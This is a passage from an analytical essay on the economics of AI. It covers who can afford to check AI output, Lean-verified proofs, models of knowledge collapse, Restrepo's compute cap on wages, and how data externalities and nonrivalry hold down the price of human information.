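| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can judge it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work and nobody can readily judge it |

The gap in the model is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose these shares are 40% and 60%, and hard tasks are no harder to check than easy ones. Then 24% of all tasks are safe, meaning AI can do them and people can check them, and 16% are risky because AI can do them but people can't check them, even though the gap is negative. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80% of tasks, with 48% of all tasks safe and 32% risky. Safe output has also doubled,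 so checking has not yet limited its growth. Checking does limit it once AI can do every task, because safe output then stops at 60%.

### Who pays for a check

If anyone can buy AI output for little more than the cost of computing, buyers will pay extra mainly for assurance that the output is right. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect profits to move to people and companies that can check the work and compensate the customer if it fails. These sellers would offer a guaranteed result rather than an AI agent.

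How much checking companies buy depends on who bears the losses from mistakes. Suppose 1% of an AI's jobs contain a mistake that costs somebody $100,000, and an expert could prevent these mistakes for $300 a job. The expert would prevent an average loss of $1,000 a job, so a company that has to pay the whole loss would gain by hiring one, but a company that pays only a tenth of it would avoid just $100 a job, which is less than the expert's fee. Demand for human checkers therefore depends on courts and insurers as well as on what the checkers know.

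Better experts can also cost more per check. If wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much. Whoever guarantees results needs enough money to pay claims, which few individual experts have. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to end up working for a few large underwriters.

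However, checking doesn't have to grow as fast as output. If 1% of jobs contain a mistake, someone who inspects 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the AI did ten thousand jobs or ten million. Catalini and colleagues agree that firms will resort to sampling, but point out that this leaves the rest of the work unchecked. That is a much more serious problem for a bank that one hidden mistake could ruin than for a shop that occasionally orders too much milk.

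### When AI checks AI

A firm that finds experts expensive could have a second AI do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing power does. Catalini and colleagues call this a false-confidence trap, because an AI is likely to accept a plausible mistake it would have made itself.

Suppose an AI gets 10% of its work wrong. Half of these mistakes come from blind spots that all its copies share, and a copy checking the work catches 90% of the rest. That check leaves 5.5% of the work wrong, and checks by more copies can't bring that below 5%. A person who then catches only 60% of both kinds of mistakes would reduce the 5.5% to 2.2%.

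This is the best argument for human checkers, but it depends heavily on the size of the shared blind spot. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors but do not estimate it. An AI from another developer might have different blind spots. People are also not fully independent checkers, since Byun and Wilder found that human forecasters' errors overlap with those of language models.

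### A proof of 17 million lines

In mathematics, a program that works quite differently from the AI can check the AI's work. Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language, and the program checks them regardless of how persuasive they sound. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic.

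Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. In a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran an independent checker on 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors. Different checkers are less likely to all miss the same error, which matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through.

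People still had to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes it in Lean for all "natural numbers" has included zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. That slip would be noticed, because nobody could prove the theorem. A slip that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass every check.

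For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement and put it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two programs then confirmed that the 17-million-line proof establishes exactly that statement. People had to check very little compared with the length of the proof, and their check doesn't need to be repeated for later proofs that use the same definitions.

In other areas people have more to read. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof works, since wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false. Some of the evidence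 about what the statement means therefore comes from the machine.

Readers can also misjudge what a machine has checked. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper might easily assume so.

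Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers. In this field, checking gets easier as AI improves, which is the opposite of what Catalini and colleagues assume about work in general. They already count mathematical proofs as easy to verify, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute their model, but it does show that the boundary of the safe zone can move and that AI can help move it.

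A correct proof may still teach people very little at first. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein began a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

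### Which work resembles mathematics

Work is like mathematics if someone can say in advance exactly what would make it right, and there is a quick test that doesn't rely on an AI's opinion. Most work only partly meets these conditions.

| Work | What a machine can test | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Computer program | Whether it passes its tests | A security flaw that no test covers |
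| Shop's daily order | Yesterday's forecast against yesterday's sales | Customers who left because the shelf was empty |
| Diagnosis | Agreement with later test results | A patient who went home and never came back |
| New drug | Its effect in the laboratory | Harm that takes years to appear, as with thalidomide |
| Company strategy | This quarter's figures | Risks that appear only in a crisis |

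A shop manager has a weak claim to be a necessary checker of an AI's sales forecast, because sales figures will show within a day whether it was accurate. A doctor has a stronger claim when the outcome takes years to appear or the hospital never hears of it. But slow feedback also makes it harder for the doctor to learn. Catalini and colleagues assume that an experienced person can foresee a distant outcome. That assumption needs testing for each job, since someone who has never found out how their decisions turned out may have become more confident without getting much better at predicting outcomes.

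### Where the next checkers come from

Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract partly by drafting contracts. If AI does the drafting, firms save money now and may have nobody to check contracts in twenty years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, and write the yearly change in experience as

change in S = routine work + simulated practice − d × S

where d is the rate at which experience fades or becomes outdated. Suppose routine work adds 0.5 a year, nobody uses simulations, and d is 10%. Experience then settles at 5. If AI takes over four-fifths of the routine work, experience drifts down towards 1. After ten years it is about 2.5, and by the earlier formula each check costs twice as much.

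In support, Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This decline in hiring beginners is what Claudia Sahm worried about for White House economists, but it doesn't yet show that firms are running out of experts. Today's experts trained before the change, so a shortage would take years to appear.

Simulated practice could make up for the lost experience. In the example, 0.4 a year would replace all of it, and MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) reports Catalini's view that AI could compress years of experience into months. But somebody would have to pay for this practice, whereas juniors used to earn money while they learned. Catalini and colleagues also see a limit to simulation, because AI can learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. Simulators would therefore provide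 the best training for tasks where people are needed least.

Experts who correct AI work also help to replace themselves. When a senior lawyer corrects a contract written by an AI, the correction becomes training data for the next model. Lawyers might all be better off if none supplied this data, but a lawyer who refuses loses the fee, and a competitor supplies much the same knowledge anyway. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse.

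The curse is bad for the lawyer's income, but it doesn't necessarily leave society short of people to check AI work. If the AI really learns what the lawyer knew, it makes fewer mistakes, and there is less to check. But the AI might instead learn to write contracts the lawyer would usually approve without learning to recognise the rare one the lawyer would reject. Firms might then let the lawyer go while they still need someone to catch those rare contracts.

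*Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a society's ability to check AI output as a public good. People who let an AI think for them consider what they personally lose, but not the loss to everyone who relied on them to spot mistakes.

### Knowledge as a by-product

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, apply similar reasoning to everything a community knows. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. The model represents each as a number that people try to predict. The general number is the same for everybody and changes by a small random step, with variance Σ², each period because new diseases and treatments appear. The specific number differs from person to person, with variance σ².

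When people make an effort to learn, they get a private signal about their own case and also produce a weak public signal about the general state. For example, an engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly by fixing their own system, but a public write-up helps everyone who runs into the bug later. No single contribution noticeably improves what its author knows, so people choose their effort only for the private benefit. The community pools the public signals and passes them on to the next generation.

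Let X be the precision of shared knowledge, meaning 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error, and let Y be the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. Then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + P × e) + Σ²

Y = 1/σ² + λ × e + τ

where e is each person's effort, P is how much that effort adds to shared knowledge once pooled, λ is how much it teaches people about their own case, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice about that case. Effort adds to both kinds of knowledge, but the AI's advice adds only to Y. The Σ² in the first line is why shared knowledge decays when nobody renews it.

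A prediction succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth. Let G(p) be the chance of success at precision p, which is about 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at 4. A person's average payoff is

b × G(X) + c × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

where b is the value of general knowledge by itself, c is the extra value of having both kinds, and the last term is the cost of effort. Specific knowledge has no value by itself, because the model assumes that people can't use advice about their own case without some general understanding. General knowledge therefore makes effort more worthwhile, and accurate AI advice makes it less so.

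### Why more accurate advice can leave people worse off

Suppose, for example, that b = 0, c = 1, σ² = 1, λ = 5, Σ² = 0.2 and α = 1.2, with P set (at about 127) so that shared knowledge settles at a precision of 4 without AI. The table shows where the community ends up if it starts at that precision.

| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Effort, compared with no AI | Shared knowledge (X) | General prediction right | Specific prediction right | Average payoff |
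|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 95% | 80% | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3.1 | 92% | 83% | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 11% | 2.2 | 86% | 85% | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 3% | 1.4 | 76% | 86% | 0.66 |
| 1.3 | 1% | 0.8 | 63% | 87% | 0.55 |
| 1.4 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 88% | 0 |

At first people gain, because they get better advice, spare themselves most of the effort and lose little general knowledge. Further improvements in the advice help less and less, since people already predict their own cases well, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. The payoff therefore peaks at a τ of about 0.7. Beyond about 1.32, the community can't sustain any shared knowledge, and its level falls towards zero wherever it starts.

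Below that threshold, the outcome can depend on how much shared knowledge a community starts with. At a τ of 1.2, shared knowledge that starts below about 0.09 would also fall to zero, because the community's members would know too little for further effort to be worthwhile.

If everyone in the example stopped making an effort, the chance of getting the general prediction right would fall slowly, from 95% to about 50% after ten generations and 18% after a hundred. In the model, people's knowledge gradually goes out of date, though they never forget any of it.

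Collapse at a finite level of accuracy also requires people to respond strongly to incentives. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), has to exceed 4 (it is 5 in the example), so a 10% fall in the reward for effort would reduce effort by more than a third. When effort is less elastic, better advice still erodes shared knowledge, and sufficiently accurate advice still makes people worse off, but shared knowledge never falls to zero. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has estimated this elasticity for the model, although its most alarming result, collapse, depends on it. The elasticity probably differs between fields. It is presumably lower for doctors, who must train for years, than for hobby programmers.

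The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge is also doubtful, since a patient can take the right tablet without knowing how it works. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that somebody has to know, and that AI systems learn from what people have discovered, but their model doesn't include that dependence. In their equations, the AI's advice about individual cases stays just as accurate while general knowledge disappears.

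### If AI makes discoveries of its own

Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this by letting AI add to shared knowledge directly, through synthetic data. If the data contribute a precision of s in each period, the first equation becomes

1/X(next) = 1/(X + P × e + s) + Σ²

Shared knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, but they prove that it still shrinks as AI advice improves. They conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge.

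Synthetic data can change the effect on people's welfare, however. Without AI, human effort in the example adds 16 to shared precision in each period. Suppose synthetic data add only 0.64, or 4% of that. Even with no human effort, shared knowledge then settles at about 1.5, and people get the general prediction right 78% of the time. With nearly perfect advice about their own cases, their average payoff would be about 0.78, higher than the earlier peak of 0.75. A fairly small stream of machine discoveries could therefore make very accurate AI better for people than moderately accurate AI, even though people would know less.

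Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof checking as an area where AI can produce new knowledge of this kind, and the Riemann proof fits that description. They expect less from synthetic data where tests are slow or unreliable, for much the same reason that models trained on their own output can deteriorate. AI could therefore replenish shared knowledge mostly in fields where human checkers are least needed.

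### Blurring the advice or pooling the knowledge

One remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate by adding random noise to it:

1/τ(blurred) = 1/τ + variance of the noise

In the example, the best precision for the advice is 0.7, so advice with a precision of 2 would need added noise with a variance of about 0.93. If a community's shared knowledge had already fallen too far, the community would have to withhold the advice completely until people had rebuilt enough of that knowledge, and then cap the advice's accuracy permanently.

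Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and that seems right. A hospital would have to give today's patients worse advice for the benefit of future ones. The cap would also be difficult to enforce, because anyone with access to an unblurred model would have an advantage.

Pooling human knowledge better, by contrast, always makes people better off in the model. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) mentions public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to do it. But the protection grows slowly. Doubling P in the example raises the collapse threshold only from 1.32 to about 1.52. AI might do some of the pooling, but if effort is as elastic as in the example, each unit of precision in its advice would have to come with a roughly twelvefold improvement in pooling to keep shared knowledge from eventually vanishing.

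The kind of AI system that pools knowledge also matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that local or specialised systems reliably improve what people learn from one another, whereas replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. Mathlib is a reassuring example of pooling because it is specialised and carefully checked, and AI has made it more useful.

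### Has shared knowledge begun to shrink?

The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared the fall with trends on similar platforms and in places with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in such websites can't easily explain it. Activity has kept falling since, to levels last seen years earlier. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found people read and wrote Wikipedia articles less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

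These findings support the first step of the argument, that people contribute less in public when an AI can answer them privately, but they don't show that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Some of the questions people stopped posting may also have already been answered on the website. And AI may free people to work on harder problems and publish what they find, which could increase shared knowledge. The better test would be whether new and difficult problems still get public solutions, from people or machines, as often as they used to.

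### The missing grandmothers

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out the people who have traditionally kept knowledge alive. She points out that everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problems, whereas real generations overlap and people want different things. Some older experts teach, write and correct others because they care about their apprentices or their reputation, and an AI that advises beginners doesn't remove those motives. Robbins compares these experts to the grandmother, who in human evolution helped her descendants survive long after she had stopped having children.

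Mathematically, such people have the same effect as synthetic data. They add to shared knowledge in every period, however little effort everyone else makes, so it can't fall to zero. The example suggests that a small number of them could prevent a collapse, though accuracy would still fall noticeably. If they supplied 4% of what the whole community used to contribute, people would get the general prediction right 78% of the time, compared with 95% before AI.

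Robbins proposes permanent posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for senior practitioners who would audit AI output and turn the failures they find into better standards and training data. Catalini and colleagues would have much the same people check AI work. But today's senior practitioners learned their trade by doing the junior work that AI is now taking over. A hospital that wants experienced doctors to audit its AI in 2050 probably has to let some young doctors make diagnoses without it now.

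## What human information earns

Supplying information is work. A doctor who audits an AI's diagnoses spends hours on it, and so does someone filling in a survey. An economist might therefore expect the market to price information much as it prices other labour. If machines hold down wages in general, they would also hold down pay for supplying information, however useful it is.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what labour would earn in an economy with AGI. He assumes that computing power, or compute, grows without limit, and that some finite amount of it can eventually replace a person at any task. The amount of a task that gets done is

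X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. Until somebody invents a program for the task, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every task with a finite α, though α may still be very large. He thinks enough compute could make up even for a therapist's human touch, but it might cost too much to be practical.

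He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing unless it gets more and more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. Energy production and science are probably examples. People value supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

To see how AGI affects wages, suppose an economy has 100 workers and two bottleneck tasks, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of the two tasks done. One unit of compute can replace a worker at the easy task. Only people can do the hard task until AGI arrives, after which four units of compute can replace a worker there too.

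| Units of compute | Output without AGI | Wage without AGI | Output with AGI | Wage with AGI | Labour share with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

Without AGI, extra compute makes the people who can do the hard task more valuable, and their wages keep rising. With AGI, the economy produces far more, but no employer will pay a worker more than the price of the four units of compute that could do the same job. Beyond 400 units, the example reduces to

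output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × workers)

so compute and workers simply add up, and each worker earns ¼ × 4 = 1. Restrepo proves that this happens in a wide class of economies. Compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, wages settle at or below the price of the compute that would replace the worker, and the labour share tends to zero. People doing supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this cap, because otherwise it would pay to automate them.

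In the example, if the program for the hard task arrives while compute is scarce, wages rise gradually to 1 and stop. If it arrives when the economy already has 10,000 units of compute, wages drop immediately from 5 to 1.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation. Some of them could set up a no-AGI zone and produce things the old way. If the zone would produce more than its members earn outside it, a competitive economy would already have created it. This holds in the example, where workers earn 0.5 with no compute and 1 with AGI, but a worker who was earning 5 just before AGI would still take a large pay cut.

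### The price of a brain's worth of compute

Current rental prices give a rough idea of where the cap might be. In mid-October, an hour on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, cost $2.74 based on actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision AI models commonly use.

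Nobody knows how many operations per second it takes to match a human brain. Restrepo uses estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. An investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy concluded that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does.

| Operations per second to match a brain | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.74 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $27 |
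| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $2,740 |

The figures range from below the minimum wage in many rich countries to more than most surgeons earn. Real programs also rarely use a chip's full speed, and a good program for a particular job might need far less computing than a whole brain does.

The price of compute is uncertain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the implied rental prices of two of Nvidia's newer chips moved in opposite directions in one week of November, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. AGI could also push the price up by creating more uses for compute. In the example with 10,000 units, a unit of compute earns 0.05 before AGI and 0.25 after it. The table therefore illustrates how the cap works but is a poor forecast of anyone's wage.

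Labour's share could also take a long time to approach zero. In Restrepo's model it can't exceed

human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is what it would take to replace everybody. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁴. Restrepo puts the world's machines at about 10²¹, using a 2023 source, so the figure is surely higher now. Starting from 10²¹, machine compute would have to double about 20 times before this limit fell below 1%, or about 30 times if a brain is worth 10¹⁸.

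### What Restrepo's critics dispute

In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people at everything. For example, fans watch athletes partly because the athletes are human. They add that this limit may not matter much for growth, since machines could expand the economy without limit while doing only some of its tasks.

They also question the assumption that doubling labour and compute doubles output, because an economy might run short of something neither can make, such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo accepts that his no-AGI zone is less secure if it has to compete with machines for scarce resources, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. The economist Seth Benzell is less optimistic. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode with Fradkin, he compares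 the zone to the idea that anyone can go into the forest and carve a knife, and points out that a powerful AI might take the wood first.

Thompson and colleagues think workers are far from certain to gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work. Historically, wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than the value of what they contribute.

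Their remaining objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that machines can already do, which found that people would stay cheaper for some of these tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. One of their examples is now out of date. In 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16%, and they suggested that beating people might take vastly more compute. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

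Most of these objections affect when the cap starts to matter, or who falls under it. They don't give an employer a reason to pay $50 for something a machine does equally well for $27. Benzell and Fradkin reach a similar position. Benzell thinks labour's share will very probably fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60% to perhaps 5–20%, but gives less than a 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. He gives about a 70% chance that real wages will be higher than today's.

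### A fact that compute cannot reproduce

Some human signals don't fit Restrepo's assumption that α is finite. If a patient's past answers leave open whether she wants an operation today, no amount of calculation on those answers can settle it. In the model's terms, α is infinite for that fact, so the price of compute doesn't cap the value of her answer.

The value of information, rather than the cost of compute, caps what people can earn by providing it. Suppose a travel company's AI is 80% sure that a customer would prefer the mountains to the sea, and a wrong booking wastes $200. Asking the customer prevents an average loss of $40. If a digital twin of the customer makes the AI 95% sure, asking is worth only $10. Better predictions therefore lower this cap, just as cheaper compute lowers a cap set by computing costs.

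Unlike the wage in Restrepo's model, this value grows with the economy. If getting the holiday wrong costs ten times as much, the answer is worth ten times as much. If not knowing what people want wastes 2% of everything the economy produces, the missing information is worth 2% of output, whether output is 2,600 or 250,100. If people received all of that, their share of income would not tend to zero.

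This is probably the best economic case for the lasting value of human input. But it covers little of what people are now paid to know, since compute can in principle read a radiologist's scans or do a labeller's fact-checking. Even where human information is valuable, there are good reasons to expect its price to be low.

### One sale can serve everyone

Economists call data nonrival because any number of firms can use the same medical record at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give the example of software that learns to recognise skin cancer from labelled photographs. Each hospital could train the software on photographs of its own patients, but it would work better for every hospital if it were trained on photographs from all of them.

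In their simplest model, each firm's output depends on its labour and on its data raised to a power η, and using the product generates more data. Suppose there are ten firms, η is 0.1, and a unit of data is equally useful to a firm whether it comes from that firm or another. If the ten firms share all their data, each produces about 31% more with the same workers and without collecting any extra data at the start.

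Nonrivalry can help or hurt the person who supplied the data. A patient who controlled her record could sell it to a thousand firms for $1 each. But if the first buyer can pass it on, she may get only $1, and later buyers will pay just the cost of a copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that competition pushes prices down to the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is almost nothing. It argues that AI makes this worse because it can extract what is useful from a text without copying the parts the law protects.

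A company that already has the data may prefer to keep it from rivals. Jones and Tonetti call this hoarding and consider it a serious waste. Hoarding limits how many firms benefit from the data, but it gives the company no reason to pay the patient again.

### Other people's data reveal yours

Data about one person usually reveal something about others. This effect on others is called a data externality, and the price paid to the person who shares the data doesn't account for it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this externality can push data prices down.

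Suppose a platform wants to know the tastes of two people, Ann and Bob. It would pay $100 for perfect knowledge of either person's tastes, and each of them would need $50 to give up that much privacy. Their data are noisy, so each person's data remove only half of the uncertainty about that person. If their tastes are unrelated, the platform has to pay each of them $25, half of the $50.

If their tastes have a correlation of ρ, Bob's data alone remove a share ρ²/2 of the uncertainty about Ann. She has already lost that much privacy and can't get it back by refusing to sell. The platform has to compensate her only for the further loss that her own data cause, which gives a price of

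$50 × (2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

| Correlation | Price paid to each | Total paid | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | $50 | $100 |
| 0.5 | $20.42 | $41 | $107 |
| 0.9 | $11.10 | $22 | $125 |

As the correlation between two people's data rises, the platform learns more and pays less. Above a correlation of about 0.85, it can buy both people's data for less than it would pay for one person's alone. People may even sell when they shouldn't. At a correlation of 0.9, both people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model share their data even if each values privacy at 2.8 times what the platform gains. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

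These prices compensate people for lost privacy, so someone who doesn't mind being known would get nothing. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a larger market with a more specific source of harm. An intermediary collects data on what customers are willing to pay for a product and sells the data to the firm that sets the price. Customers then lose money because the firm can raise the price when demand is strong.

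Suppose customers know exactly what the product is worth to them, and that value varies with a standard deviation of $10. Half of the variance comes from tastes they all share, and the rest is personal. The intermediary sells only anonymous data, so everyone faces the same price.

| Customers | What the firm pays for the data | What all customers receive | What each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $138 | $37.50 | $3.75 |
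| 1,000 | $12,513 | $37.50 | 3.75 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $12.5 million | $37.50 | 0.004 cents |

The total paid to customers doesn't rise, because each customer is paid only for what their own data add. Bergemann and colleagues prove that as markets of this type grow, the payment per person approaches zero and the total stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of customers.

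Customers would earn more from personal information. If the intermediary sold data with names attached, so that the firm could charge each customer a different price, other people's data would not reveal the personal half of a customer's tastes. In a large market, each customer in the example would then receive about $18.75. But the firm would pay only $25 per customer, leaving the intermediary $6.25, compared with nearly $12.50 from anonymous data. Personal information can therefore go unsold even though it escapes the externality, because the intermediary makes more from data on average tastes.

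### The ten-thousand-and-first answer

The value of one more answer falls quickly as answers accumulate, even if the answers are independent of one another. Suppose a pollster asks 10,000 randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question, and half say yes. The standard error, a measure of how far the result typically is from the truth, is 0.5 percentage points. One more answer reduces it by 0.000025 percentage points.

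If a client would pay $100,000 for each point taken off the standard error, one more answer after the first 10,000 is worth $2.50, compared with about $2,480 for one more after the first 100. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 is worth $450,000 to the client, but paying the 9,900 additional people $2.50 each would cost less than $25,000.

The same thing happens with commercial data. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which found that a product's forecast improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on that product. Data on more products in the same category did not seem to help much.

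Diminishing returns matter much less when a travel company wants to know where a particular customer would like to go next summer. But the customer also benefits from the company knowing this, so they will usually share it for free.

### Wishes that people reveal for nothing

Someone who wants a coffee has to order one, which tells the café what they want. Patients tell a surgeon whether they consent, and voters report their preferences without expecting payment. In all these cases, people who kept the information secret would go without the thing they want.

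Online services collect a great deal of information from people's ordinary use of them. Bergemann and colleagues note that the research company Nielsen pays people for records of their browsing and shopping, while Google and Facebook mostly offer free services in exchange. A search engine also gets information from which results its users click, without asking them to fill in a form.

Purchases don't show everything people want. Sony couldn't have learned about demand for the Walkman from purchases before anyone sold one, and a sale doesn't show what the customer would have preferred if the shop had stocked it. Companies may keep paying for this kind of information. Purchases also show only what people with money to spend want. If wages fell to almost nothing and no other income replaced them, a poor person's wishes would have little commercial value, however hard they were to predict.

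So the 2% of output in the earlier example may well exist without appearing as income. People would receive part of it as holidays and meals that suit them better, which is a real benefit but gives them no money for rent.

### Why some experts still earn a lot

People who sell information to AI companies and researchers earn very different amounts. An ordinary preference label costs about $1.30, and Twin-2K-500 participants received about 7 cents a question, but Mercor offered poets $150 an hour.

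That rate is more than five times the $27 an hour that a brain's worth of compute would cost at 10¹⁶ operations a second. This is consistent with Restrepo's model, in which people earn a premium while only they can do a bottleneck task, as the workers in the example did when they earned 5. The premium disappears when a program learns the last task that their skill is good for, and the poets may be training that program.

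The four reasons for low prices also affect the poet and the survey respondent differently. Few people can judge a poem well, so a company can't replace a good judge with just anyone, and it has not yet collected 10,000 similar opinions. Poets rarely reveal these judgements in a form a company can use, so the company has to ask for them. Only nonrivalry applies fully to the poet, and for now it helps the poet, because one lesson serves every user.

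Demand may therefore keep moving towards rarer information as common kinds become plentiful. According to a headline in The Information, Anthropic wants drug data and biotech companies don't want to hand it over. Those companies can refuse because their records are hard to get elsewhere. The individual patients and technicians whose data and work went into the records are in a weaker position, and nothing in the headline suggests they would share in the price.

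An hourly rate is also a poor guide to whether someone can make a living, which depends more on how many hours of work are available over several years.

### Could people bargain for more?

Some economists and computer scientists want to treat data as labour. They argue that technology companies can't do without people's data and may pay too little for it because they have market power. In *Each Instance of "AI Utility" Stems from Some Human Act(s)*, Vincent (2025) makes the broader claim that everything useful an AI does depends partly on people who once recorded or ranked information. He considers a possible counterexample, a program that learns chess by playing itself, and argues that somebody still had to write down the rules.

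The premise is largely right, but it concerns the total value of human information, whereas pay usually depends on marginal value. For example, writing down the rules of chess was indispensable, but nobody needs to do it again.

The simplest proposal is to let people own their data and sell them. Jones and Tonetti favour this because people, unlike a company guarding its advantage, have good reason to sell their data to every interested firm. In their numerical examples, individual ownership brings the economy close to the best possible outcome. It deals with nonrivalry reasonably well, as long as buyers can't resell the data. It doesn't fix the externality, since Bob can still sell data that reveal Ann's tastes. It also leaves the value of the ten-thousand-and-first answer at $2.50. A right to payment for purchase records might not help much either, because a shop could pay customers five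 cents for the record and add five cents to the price.

Bargaining together is more promising than bargaining alone, because the company loses everyone's data if talks fail. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, patients and other groups pool their information and let a trusted organisation negotiate with AI companies. Such a data union could demand payment and restrict what companies do with the data.

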